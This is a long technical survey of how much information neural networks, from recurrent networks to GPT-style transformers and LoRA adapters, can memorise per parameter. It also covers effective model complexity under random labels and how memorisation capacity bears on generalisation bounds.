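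For binary labels, the guess-corrected count has an exact meaning that doesn't depend on the conjecture. Suppose we flip one training label and retrain with everything else the same, including the algorithm's random choices. If the answer for that example stays the same, it is right for one label and wrong for the other, so it is right half the time. If the answer changes, it is either right with either label or wrong with either label. The guess-corrected count is therefore the expected number of examples whose answers are right with either label, minus the expected number whose answers are wrong with either label.

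For 21-nearest-neighbour, the answer for an image depends on that image's own label only when the other 20 votes split evenly, which happens for 17.6% of images, or about 53 out of 300. In the majority scheme, an answer depends on its own label when the other two labels in its group disagree, which happens half the time. About 500 of the 1,000 answers therefore depend on their own labels, although the scheme stores only 333 bits.

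## How many bits neural networks store per parameter

Dividing the stored bits by the number of parameters lets us compare networks of different sizes. Published measurements on random data range from about 0.8 to 6 bits per parameter, although computers usually hold each parameter in 16 or 32 bits.

### Training on ever larger random datasets

Most of the measurements follow the same protocol:

1. Generate a random dataset that contains a known number of bits.
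2. Train the network on it and calculate how many of those bits it stored.
3. Repeat with larger datasets until the stored total stops rising.
4. Divide the largest total by the number of trained parameters.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the protocol to adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that people train on top of a language model while its own parameters stay fixed. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 options, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. One adapter with 38,400 parameters gave these results:

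| Sequences | Bits in the dataset | Bits stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 436 | 307,000 | 109,000 | 2.8 |
| 872 | 614,000 | 118,000 | 3.1 |
| 1,744 | 1,228,000 | 121,000 | 3.2 |

Quadrupling the data raised the stored total by only 11%, so the adapter was nearly full. The total is still a lower limit on what the adapter could hold.

### Recurrent networks

In 2016, Collins and colleagues took this approach with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, passing an internal state from each step to the next. They wondered whether these networks had a capacity like the linear classifier's two labels per weight.

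Each input was a random string of binary digits with one random binary label, which the network had to output a few steps later. An automatic tuner chose the number of examples, the learning rate and other settings to maximise the mutual information between the network's answers and the labels. With too few examples there is little to store, and with too many the accuracy falls. The best dataset size was very close to the number of bits stored, which means the network could memorise the chosen datasets almost completely.

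The networks stored 3 to 6 bits per parameter, with an average of about 5. Total storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters over several orders of magnitude. Collins and colleagues trusted the estimates for large networks more, partly because biases (adjustable offsets) make up a larger share of the parameters in small ones.

Simple recurrent networks stored slightly more bits per parameter than designs such as the LSTM, which has gates that control what the network keeps from one step to the next. But they were far harder to train. Each figure is the best of more than 1,000 training runs. Collins and colleagues concluded that earlier comparisons between designs had mostly measured how easy each design was to train.

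Giving the network more steps before it produced an answer also raised its capacity, but the gains soon became small. The known upper bound from the VC dimension grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it does not explain why the gains shrank.

### GPT-style language models

Morris and colleagues measured how many bits small GPT-style transformers store. These models predict each token in a sequence from the tokens before it. The training data were random sequences of the kind described above, with 64 tokens per sequence and 2,048 options for each token. The models had between roughly 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and each trained for a million steps. Morris and colleagues counted the stored bits as the saving in code length, which they calculated from the model's predicted probabilities.

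As the dataset grew, the total number of bits each model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The mean was 3.51 with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, and individual models ranged from 2.86 to 4.23. Doubling the precision therefore raised storage by only 9%, so training used very few of the extra bits. *How much can language models memorize?*, the version of the paper presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, also gives about 3.6.

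At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can store 3.6 million bits, or about 5,100 of the random sequences. Morris and colleagues tested this figure on other kinds of random data by keeping the number of sequences fixed and varying either their length or the number of possible tokens. The figure predicted the total number of bits stored with an average error of less than 2%.

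Tan and colleagues independently got a similar result. When they trained all 2.2 million parameters of a small language model in 32-bit precision, it stored 3.95 bits per parameter.

### Separating memorisation from generalisation

Morris and colleagues wanted a definition that would also work for ordinary text, which a model can predict well without having stored it. Let X be the dataset, M the trained model and T the process that generated the data. They define total memorisation as the mutual information I(X, M), and split it into two parts. Unintended memorisation is

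H(X | T) − H(X | T, M),

the information that the model adds about the dataset for someone who already knows the process. Generalisation is the rest of the total.

For example, suppose one of 1,024 equally likely rules determines 1,000 binary labels, and noise then flips each label with a probability of 10%. The choice of rule carries 10 bits and the noise carries about 469. If the labels are enough to identify the rule, a lookup table that stores them all has a total memorisation of about 479 bits, of which about 469 are unintended. A model that has learned only the rule has a total of 10 bits, all of which count as generalisation. With uniform random labels, knowing how the labels were generated does not help to predict them, so all memorisation is unintended and the total measures capacity.

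Nobody knows the exact process that generates real text, so Morris and colleagues used a separate reference model in its place. Their estimate of unintended memorisation therefore depends on how good that model is.

When models of fixed size were trained on increasing amounts of text, unintended memorisation rose until it reached the model's capacity, then fell as the models began to generalise. The error on new data rose and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. In these experiments, double descent began when the information in the training data exceeded the model's capacity. It began at the same point with random sequences, where the best possible prediction for new data is a uniform guess.

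Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with spare capacity can store each item separately. Once that capacity is full, it can reduce its training error further only by using patterns that many items share, and those patterns also help on new data. The timing fits this explanation, but other things change as a dataset grows, including how often the model sees each item.

### Model size and delayed generalisation

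In grokking, a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only much later. If the network has to memorise the data first, we might expect the delay to appear as soon as its capacity exceeds the size of the dataset. Song and Ye tested this in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), using small transformers that learned division modulo a prime number p. With p = 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7.

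They first measured capacity with random labels. Each example consisted of four random tokens and one random label from 115 classes, so each label carried 6.85 bits. They trained transformers with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters on datasets of 1,000 to 9,300 examples. The maximum number of bits stored rose by 0.785 for each additional parameter, with a 95% interval of 0.766 to 0.825. This is less than a quarter of the figure Morris and colleagues found.

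For the division task, the training set was half of all possible pairs of numbers, and the test set was the other half. With p = 107, the training labels carry at most about 38,000 bits. A transformer with 137,000 parameters has an estimated capacity of about 107,000 bits, 2.8 times as much. Even so, at least one of its ten training runs had no delay. With 145,000 parameters, all ten runs had a delay.

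Song and Ye explain the delay as a race between memorising and generalising. To time memorisation, they counted the epochs a network needed to reach 99% training accuracy on a random dataset of the same size. The result depended mainly on f, the fraction of the network's estimated capacity that the dataset would fill:

epochs to memorise ≈ 12 × exp(11.1 f).

A network takes about 37 epochs to memorise a dataset that fills a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 to memorise one that fills half. Larger networks therefore memorise a given dataset much faster. They also generalise faster, but the speed-up is smaller, so a large enough network memorises faster than it generalises.

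Across ten primes, the network size at which the two times were equal almost perfectly predicted the order in which delays appeared (rank correlation 0.988). It predicted the size itself less accurately, since consistent delays typically began in networks about 32% smaller. The fitted curves also implied that for primes above about 168, no network size would produce a delay in every run. In later tests, consistent delays still occurred at 173, 181 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199. This supports the idea that relative speed matters as well as capacity, though the exact boundary changes with the training settings.

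### Facts instead of random sequences

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li reported that language models can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They trained models on short biographies of invented people. The attributes, such as birth city and employer, came from lists of known length, so the number of bits in each biography was known. They used each model's errors in predicting the names and attributes to calculate how many of those bits it had learned. This measure doesn't count what a model also has to learn about how the sentences express the facts.

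*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* measures how much networks store when they memorise facts that aren't written as sentences. The network receives a subject and a relation, such as Paris and "capital of", and must output the right object. The objects are random. The experimenters looked for the narrowest network that could memorise every fact in a dataset. For datasets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, these networks stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter.

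The number of bits per parameter depends on which parameters we count. At the largest size, the facts contain about 700,000 bits, and the network has only 4,617 parameters outside its embeddings. Counting only those parameters would raise the figure to about 152 bits per parameter, even though the embeddings hold nearly all the information.

Another experiment kept the number of facts at 9,216 and changed how many entities and relations they involved. With 9,216 entities and one relation, the network needed a width of 6, which corresponds to about 2.2 bits per parameter. With 96 entities and 96 relations, it needed a width of 45, or about 1.8 bits per parameter. The total parameter count therefore predicts storage fairly well, even when the embeddings' share of those parameters changes from 99% to about a quarter.

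### Quantised and mixture-of-experts models

Quantised models save memory by using fewer bits for each parameter. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, trained models at several precisions on synthetic biographies, following Allen-Zhu and Li. The biographies contained 2.25 bits of information per parameter, so no model could score higher than that. The table gives the results for models with about 27 million parameters under two learning-rate schedules. The standard schedule lowers the rate gradually throughout training, while the other keeps it high and lowers it only during the last 10%.

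| Precision of most parameters | Stored bits per parameter, standard schedule | Stored bits per parameter, short final fall |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8 bits | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4 bits | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3 bits | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Three possible values (1.58 bits) | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Models with 8-bit parameters stored about as much as models with 16-bit parameters. Models with 4-bit parameters stored less per parameter but more per bit of memory. On the short training schedule, they stored 1.23 bits per 4-bit parameter, or 31% of the memory, compared with about 10% for 16-bit models.

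Reducing the precision after training worked much worse. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar converted trained 16-bit models to 4-bit precision, the best method kept 0.17 bits of information per parameter, and at 3-bit precision nothing measurable remained. The parameters of a 16-bit model evidently need more than 1.7 bits of precision each, even though each stores only 1.7 bits of information about the biographies.

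The three-valued models did badly on the standard schedule because they lost most of their score late in training. The drop came from one attribute, the month of birth, which these models never learned to predict. While the learning rate stayed in a certain low range, the output weights for the twelve months kept growing, and the models became extremely confident in wrong answers. Their predictions of the other attributes hardly changed.

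Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to a few of them. *MoRE* (2026) tests memorisation in such models with a synthetic phone book. There appears to be no published figure in bits per parameter for this design, and any such figure would depend on which parameters were counted. If a model used two of eight equally large experts for each input, dividing by the active expert parameters would give four times the result of dividing by all the expert parameters.

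### Why the figures differ

Here are the main measurements:

| Measurement | Network | Data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues | Recurrent networks | One random binary label per input | 3 to 6 |
| Morris and colleagues | GPT-style transformers | Random token sequences | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues | Small transformer, all parameters trained | Random token sequences | 3.95 |
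| Tan and colleagues | Adapters on the same transformer | Random token sequences | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* | One-layer transformers | Random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Language models | Synthetic biographies | About 2 |
| Paudel and Sheshappanavar | GPT-style transformers, 16-bit | Synthetic biographies | 1.72 |
| Song and Ye | Two-layer transformers | One random label per input | 0.785 |

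Networks store more bits per parameter when they are trained for longer. When Tan and colleagues trained every parameter of their small transformer, it stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The last doubling of the steps still added a few per cent. For biographies, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* reports that Allen-Zhu and Li's figure falls from 2 bits to 1 if the model sees each fact 100 times instead of 1,000. Song and Ye allowed at most 95,000 steps and often stopped earlier, while Morris and colleagues used a million. Shorter training could therefore explain part of Song and Ye's low figure, but the fourfold difference between the two groups' results is larger than the change in either of these tests.

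Measured capacity also depends on tuning. The experiments on random facts originally adjusted six training settings, including weight decay and the learning-rate schedule. When the experimenters adjusted only the learning rate and batch size, the network width needed grew roughly as the number of facts to the power of 0.75, instead of as the logarithm of that number. At that rate, the stored bits per parameter would fall as the dataset grew. The paper criticises Morris and colleagues for limited tuning and for using a fixed number of steps, so that the model sees each item less often in larger datasets. Their figure may therefore be too low, though the tuning test used a different task and doesn't show by how much.

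Researchers have studied the choice of optimiser less. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared AdamW, a standard optimiser, with the newer Muon. They found that Muon gave no capacity advantage when training ended with the short fall in the learning rate, but they tested this only on three-valued models.

Numerical precision explains little of the spread in the table. Most of the networks used 16-bit or 32-bit precision, and Morris and colleagues found only a 9% difference in bits stored per parameter between the two. Song and Ye used 32-bit precision and still got the lowest figure.

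The position of the trained parameters can affect how much they store more than their precision does. Tan and colleagues compared adapters of nearly equal size in different parts of the same transformer. Adapters in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while those in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stored 2.03.

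Tan and colleagues found that an adapter on a randomly initialised transformer stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, but the same adapter stored 3.23 when they added one trainable number that scaled the outputs. Without that number, the fixed output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2%. Encoding a token at that probability takes 5.6 bits, so the adapter could save at most about half of each token's 11 bits.

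Scoring rules can also change the result. Tan and colleagues, like Morris and colleagues, count a sequence only if its code length falls below that of a uniform guess. Before training, the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B needed an average of 1,068 bits for a random sequence, 364 more than a uniform guess, so an adapter had to save that many bits before a typical sequence could count. One adapter scored 2.22 bits per parameter on 3,200 sequences and zero on 6,400, so a test on only the larger dataset would have suggested that it could store nothing.

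Song and Ye's score has no such cut-off, so confident mistakes reduce the total. If the network gives a single correct label a probability of one in 10,000, this cancels almost all the credit for one perfectly stored label. Song and Ye did not publish a second score for the same networks, so the size of this effect is unknown. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared three scoring rules on a three-valued model with about 47 million parameters. Its capacity relative to a 16-bit model was 6%, 11% or −25%, depending on the rule.

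Song and Ye's networks were also the smallest apart from some of those trained on random facts, but small size alone is unlikely to explain their result. Very small networks do seem to store less per parameter, since the smallest network trained on random facts stored only 0.72 bits per parameter. But another network trained on random facts stored 1.80 bits per parameter with only about 3,500 parameters, fewer than any network Song and Ye used to measure capacity.

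The effect of the task is harder to judge because none of these experiments trains the same network, with the same settings, on both single labels and whole sequences. Collins and colleagues got some of the highest figures with single labels, so single-label tasks do not necessarily lead to low storage, at least in recurrent networks.

Regularisation is a plausible cause of Song and Ye's low figure. They used dropout and strong weight decay, whereas Tan and colleagues used neither in their capacity measurements. With Song and Ye's settings, weight decay alone would halve a parameter in about 700 steps, so the network has to keep relearning what it has stored. The decay also applied to the parameters that set the scale of the outputs, which could have limited the network's confidence, as in the experiment with the random transformer. Song and Ye later varied the weight decay to study delayed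 generalisation, but they used 0.785 as the capacity figure throughout instead of measuring capacity at each setting.

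## The largest randomly labelled set a network can fit

Another way to measure a network's capacity is to find the size of the largest training set it can fit without mistakes. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) calls this size the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure. With random labels, EMC measures capacity as a number of labels, which depends on the optimiser and the training time as well as the network's design.

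### Effective model complexity

Let T be a training procedure, and let S be a random training set of n labelled examples. For a small tolerance ε,

EMC(T) = max { n : the average training error of T on S is at most ε }.

The average is over random draws of the training set. Nakkiran and colleagues had no principled way to choose ε and used 0.1, which allows one wrong label in ten.

"Deep Double Descent" introduced effective model complexity (EMC) to explain double descent. As networks grew, the error on new data peaked where the EMC roughly equalled the number of training examples, which is the point where the network could only just fit them. Adding wrong labels to the data or training for longer moved the peak. VC dimension and Rademacher complexity cannot account for these shifts, because they ignore the true labels and the training procedure.

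EMC depends on the labels, and for some real labels it has no upper limit. For example, a linear classifier can fit any number of examples if a linear rule generated their labels. Using random labels rules out this kind of unlimited fit.

### A perfect fit and the most bits

The largest set that a network fits perfectly is usually not the set on which it stores the most bits. Least squares, the simple training method for linear classifiers, shows the difference. The formula for its accuracy on random binary labels gives these figures for 1,000 weights:

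| Criterion | Training examples | Training accuracy | Information bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Most bits | about 1,140 | 99.6% | about 1,100 |
| At most 10% errors | about 1,610 | 90% | about 850 |

Allowing 10% errors raises the EMC by 61%, although the classifier's answers then carry fewer bits.

A single label can also cause a failure when the threshold is strict. For example, if the search required a perfect fit, the decision tree would fail on the random Iris labels whenever the two identical flowers had different labels.

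Training time also matters more for a perfect fit. According to the curve that Song and Ye fitted to memorisation times, 1,000 epochs are enough only for datasets up to 40% of a network's estimated capacity. A search with that time limit would therefore give about 0.31 bits per parameter instead of 0.785.

### Fewer random labels than parameters

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured EMC for many kinds of network. Their search works as follows:

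1. Train the network on a small random sample.
2. If it gets every label right, draw a new, larger sample, reset the network to new random parameters and train again.
3. If it gets any label wrong, try again with three more random seeds.
4. If it still fails, stop and record the largest size that it fitted.

Requiring only 98% accuracy instead of 100% made no significant difference.

If training stops too early, a network will appear to fit fewer random labels than it can. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore checked that each run had reached a minimum of the training loss. They required the gradient to be close to zero and the loss not to have fallen for ten epochs. They also required every eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, to be at least −0.01, because a clearly negative eigenvalue means that the loss still curves downwards in some direction. These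 checks make under-training less likely, but a different run might still have found a better minimum.

The researchers used four standard image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and three tabular datasets about forest cover, income and credit. Because large networks can fit all the examples in such datasets, the researchers also generated ImageNet-20MS, a set of 20 million synthetic images in ten classes. They tuned the learning rate and batch size for each setup, and left out weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) in the main experiments.

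On ImageNet-20MS with random labels, the networks fitted significantly fewer images than they had parameters, and the number fitted grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. With the true labels, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, fitted more images than they had parameters, but multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of fully connected layers, still fitted no more images than they had parameters.

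Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues concluded that neural networks use their parameters less efficiently than linear models do. But a random label from ten classes carries 3.32 bits, so a network that fits slightly less than one label per parameter could still store about 3 bits per parameter, which is compatible with most figures from language models.

One of their experiments compared a convolutional network with 32-bit parameters to one with four times as many 8-bit parameters, which takes up the same memory. The 8-bit network fitted about one random label for every four parameters. At 3.32 bits per label, this is about 0.83 bits per parameter, or roughly a tenth of the parameter's memory. The true capacity could be higher, since the search counts only sets that the network fits perfectly.

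Ordinary training did not find solutions as compact as the theoretical constructions, such as the transformer in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, which is 14 units wide. Convolutional networks have less theory to compare with, because researchers have mostly studied fully connected ones, according to *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026).

### Architecture, optimiser and number of classes

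Some changes to the network or the data affected true and random labels in the same way, while others did not:

| Change | Examples fitted with true labels | Examples fitted with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network instead of a vision transformer or multilayer perceptron | More | More |
| Extra depth instead of extra width | More | More |
| Stochastic instead of full-batch gradient descent | More | About the same |
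| More classes | Fewer | More |

Convolutional networks fitted more random labels, which Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues attribute to the architecture's more efficient use of parameters. Better generalisation cannot explain this result, though it could explain the advantage on true labels, because convolutional networks suit photographs.

Full-batch gradient descent calculates each update from the whole training set, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch. In these experiments SGD fitted more correctly labelled images than full-batch training, and about as many as Shampoo, a more elaborate optimiser. It did so even though researchers often describe its randomness as a form of regularisation, which might be expected to reduce capacity. SGD and Shampoo had no advantage over full-batch training when the labels were random, so their advantage with correct labels probably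 came from finding patterns rather than from storing more.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues varied the number of classes by randomly merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, another collection of small photographs. They suggest that random labels are harder to fit with fewer classes because the network must give the same answer to more images that look different. The output layer also has fewer parameters when there are fewer classes, which may explain part of the effect. The difference between few and many classes is larger in bits than in labels, because a random label carries 1 bit with two classes and 6.64 bits with 100.

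### The advantage of true labels over random ones

For various convolutional networks and multilayer perceptrons, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues calculated how much larger the EMC was with true labels than with random ones:

advantage = (EMC with true labels − EMC with random labels) / EMC with random labels.

Networks with a larger advantage had a smaller generalisation gap. The correlation was −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for multilayer perceptrons.

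We should expect some correlation, because the advantage itself depends on generalisation. Suppose a network can memorise m labels and also learns a pattern that gives the right answer for a fraction g of all images. With true labels, it has to memorise only the exceptions, which are a fraction 1 − g of the images. It can therefore fit up to m/(1 − g) images, an advantage of g/(1 − g) over random labels. The advantage is 100% if the pattern is right for half of all images, and 900% if it is right for 90%. When the network makes no training errors, its generalisation gap is about 1 − g, so a larger advantage goes with a smaller gap. This model ignores the capacity needed to record which images are exceptions.

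The correlation could also arise because both quantities depend on something else, such as the size of the network. If the advantage rises steadily with size and the gap falls steadily, they will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) collected thousands of training runs on two image datasets, varying the network's width and depth, the learning rate and the training-set size. They tested whether 24 proposed measures could predict if the generalisation gap would rise or fall when a setting changed. Some measures did well on average, but these averages were misleading because every measure was always wrong for at least one kind of change.

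Small changes in training can also distort a measure. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) studied the path norm, which is calculated from the sizes of a network's trained weights. In one experiment, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the path norm from about 0.1 to at least 100,000, although the error on new data barely changed. Neither paper tested the advantage of true labels, which may be a more reliable measure. To find out, experimenters would have to change one setting at a time and check whether the advantage still predicts the gap.

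Changing memorisation directly gives better evidence about cause and effect. Becker and colleagues added a training penalty that made it harder to predict each image's extra random label from the network's internal representation. With a suitable penalty, a vision transformer's accuracy on new ImageNet images rose by 1.5% to 68.5%. But for a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, even a small penalty lowered accuracy on new images. So reducing memorisation does not always help. However, this penalty acts on the representation, and its effect on EMC is unknown.

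Predicting the generalisation gap from the advantage also takes many training runs and more labelled images than the network can fit. Anyone with that many labelled images could set some aside and measure the error on them directly.

### Width, dataset size and training time

Attri and Guth studied how the width a network needs depends on the size of the training set. They trained 240 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of three kinds of data, five training-set sizes, eight network widths and two policies for the batch size and learning rate. The data were photographs with true labels, photographs with random labels, and images of random pixels. The training sets had 3,125 to 50,000 images, and the widest network was 128 times as wide as the narrowest. Training stopped when the network got every training label right, or after 100 epochs.

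With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the width needed to fit random labels grew roughly as the number of images to the power of 0.4, so doubling the training set required a network about 32% wider. The number of parameters grows roughly as the square of the width, so the wider network had about 74% more parameters, which is fairly close to the proportional growth that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found. The exponent for width was between 0.2 and 0.4 for true labels and between 0.5 and 0.7 for random pixels.

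The two groups got opposite results for random images. Attri and Guth needed the widest networks to fit random pixels. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that networks fitted more noise images than randomly labelled photographs, and suggested that noise images are easier to separate because they lie far apart. The limit of 100 epochs may explain the difference, because training on random pixels was sometimes unstable and some of the networks that failed might have succeeded with more time.

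The finding that each random label needs fewer presentations in a larger training set comes from a network four times the standard width. Attri and Guth's fitted curve for that network has the form

t = a + b/n,

where n is the number of training images. With the fixed batch size and learning rate, a was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. The value of b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. With b at 75,000, the formula gives these numbers of presentations per image:

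| Training images | True labels | Random labels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 34 | 59 | 53 |
| 12,500 | 16 | 41 | 35 |
| 50,000 | 12 | 36 | 31 |

Attri and Guth concluded that the network does not learn each label independently of the others. However, multiplying the formula by n gives a total of an + b presentations, which suggests a simpler explanation. The b term could be a fixed number of presentations needed to get training started, equal to about 690 parameter updates at their batch size of 108. A larger training set spreads these presentations over more images, so the number per image falls even if learning one label does not directly help with another. The values of b are similar for all three kinds of data, which fits this explanation because it suggests that b has little to do with the labels.

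The second training policy does not rule this out. It kept the number of updates per epoch roughly constant but raised the learning rate in proportion to the size of the training set, so the parameters could still move further in each epoch when there were more images. A test that increased only the batch size would help to separate the two explanations. Attri and Guth also ran each combination of settings only once, and they describe the formula as a summary of their data rather than a general law.

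Even if a network only had to prepare once, it would differ from a lookup table, which can store its first entry without preparation. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) found one kind of preparation that helps with later examples. When networks train on randomly labelled photographs, their parameters align with the directions in which the photographs vary most. Networks trained this way then learned other images faster than networks that started from scratch. Images made of independent random pixels don't vary more in one direction than another, so something else must explain the results for them.

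Other experiments found that larger datasets take more epochs to memorise. Song and Ye found that the number of epochs their transformers needed grew exponentially with the fraction of capacity a dataset filled, though it barely rose at low fractions. They suggest the growth could come from interference between examples that share parameters. Attri and Guth's network may have had enough spare capacity to avoid most of this interference, because it probably had millions of parameters and random labels for all of CIFAR-10 carry only about 166,000 bits.

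Arpit and colleagues had earlier found, however, that a multilayer perceptron with 4,096 units per hidden layer needed more epochs for larger training sets, especially when they replaced images with noise. That network was also very large for its data, so spare capacity does not explain the result. The effect of dataset size may instead depend on the type of network or the training settings.

### Disagreement on new images

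The twenty networks that Attri and Guth trained on the same random labels agreed on the training images but not on new ones. With random pixels, the networks disagreed on new images about as often as if each had picked a class independently. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, had found a similar pattern in five networks trained on the same shuffled CIFAR-10 labels.

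A lookup table needs a rule for inputs it does not contain. If the rule were to return the label of the most similar stored image, using a fixed measure of similarity, twenty tables with the same entries would give the same answers on new images. The networks disagreed, which rules out this version. Tables that returned random labels for new images would also disagree, but this would not explain why the networks became more confident during training. The results are still consistent with each network acting as a lookup table with its own measure of similarity, which depends on its random starting parameters.

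Arpit and colleagues tested independence more directly by checking whether some examples were consistently easier to learn than others. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and counted how often it misclassified each example. With random inputs, the counts varied about as much as they would by chance, as expected if the network learned each example separately. With random labels on real images, the counts varied more, which suggests that the network used patterns shared by several images.

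Language-model architectures can also store separate facts in a connected form. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers on a graph with many long paths branching from a single root. The training data included every link between neighbouring points, but complete paths to only some of the endpoints. The transformers could still write out paths to the other endpoints. If they had stored the links in a lookup table, this would have taken a long chain of lookups, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue would be extremely hard to learn without step-by-step training. Instead, the learned embeddings reflected distances in the graph, even between points that had never appeared together in training. But the links in a graph form a larger structure, so a network may store truly random labels differently.

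## What memorisation capacity implies about generalisation

An algorithm that can memorise very little has a small generalisation gap on any data, but one that can memorise a lot may have a large or small gap, depending on what it learns from its training data. A small gap does not guarantee good predictions. For example, a classifier that answers A for every input has no gap on average, because the training set doesn't affect it, but it may be wrong half the time.

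### The Rademacher bound

Suppose we pick a classifier before seeing any data and then test it on 50,000 examples. The measured error will nearly always be within half a percentage point of the true error. Training spoils this estimate because it uses the same examples to choose the classifier, and a flexible hypothesis class usually contains some classifier that happens to suit them. The Rademacher complexity R, which is the best average correlation with random plus-or-minus-one labels, limits how much this matters. Becker and colleagues quote the standard result for binary classification. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

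true error ≤ training error + R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The proof compares the training set with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Both come from the same source, so swapping a pair of examples between them makes no difference on average. If a coin flip decides each swap, the difference between a classifier's error rates on the two samples becomes a correlation between its errors and random signs. So a class that correlates only weakly with random signs is unlikely to contain a classifier that does much better on one sample than on the other.

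For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.018. A linear classifier with ten weights has a Rademacher complexity of at most 0.058 on that many inputs, so its true error exceeds its training error by at most 0.077. If a class can fit every labeling, R is 1 and the bound is vacuous, meaning that it holds for any true error.

A generalisation bound that holds for every possible source of labels cannot be smaller than R/2, where R is the Rademacher complexity. When the labels are random, the classifier in the class that best fits the training data has an average training error of (1 − R)/2 and a true error of 1/2, so the average gap between them is R/2.

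A label recording score gives only a lower estimate of R, so putting that estimate into the formula would not give a valid guarantee.

### The Xu–Raginsky bound

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, based their bound on I, the mutual information between the training set and the trained model. If the loss on each example is between 0 and 1, as it is when we count errors, the expected gap is at most

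√(I/(2n)),

with I in nats. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

The formula comes from comparing each trained model's error on its own training set with its error on an independent dataset, which on average equals its true error. The mutual information I measures how far the real pairing of models and training sets is from an independent pairing. An average of n losses between 0 and 1 varies so little by chance that shifting its mean by g requires at least 2ng² nats of mutual information. Solving I ≥ 2ng² for g gives the bound.

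With 50,000 examples, the bound guarantees an expected gap of at most 0.05 only if I is at most 2 × 50,000 × 0.05² = 250 nats (361 bits), or about one bit for every 140 examples. A model that stores a random binary label for every example holds 50,000 bits (34,657 nats) about the labels, which gives a bound of 0.59, while the true gap is 0.5. In this case, the proof can treat the inputs as fixed and count only information about the labels, because newly drawn random labels produce an error of 0.5 on old and new inputs alike.

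The bound can be far too pessimistic for a particular algorithm. A lookup table that stores 361 of the random labels in its 361 bits has a true gap of only 0.0036. But an efficient code of about the same size could reach 55% accuracy on all 50,000 labels, a gap of 0.05, so the bound cannot be much tighter unless we know how the algorithm uses its storage.

*Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) instead uses the information that the model carries about each example separately. For losses between 0 and 1, its bound is the average of √(Iᵢ/2), where Iᵢ is the information about example i. For example, the scheme that stores the majority class of every three random labels is right 75% of the time, so its true gap is 0.25. The bound based on total information gives 0.34, and the one based on single examples gives 0.256.

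Both bounds limit the average gap over many training sets. Xu and Raginsky also proved a guarantee for individual training sets, but its conditions are much stricter. With 50,000 examples, it ensures a gap below 0.05 with 95% probability only if the model carries no more than roughly 3 nats of information about its training set.

For neural networks, I is hard to limit. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that I is infinite when a deterministic algorithm turns continuous data into continuous parameters, which makes the bound vacuous. Computers store parameters with limited precision, which makes I finite, but the bound can still be vacuous. A network with 1.65 million 32-bit parameters could hold 53 million bits. If I were that large, the bound for 50,000 examples would be about 19, although no error rate can exceed 1.

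### The same network can memorise or generalise

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained four standard networks on CIFAR-10, including reduced versions of the convolutional networks Inception and AlexNet. They trained each network once with the true labels and once with random ones. Without regularisation, all four classified every training image correctly when the labels were true.

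| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on new images, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% |
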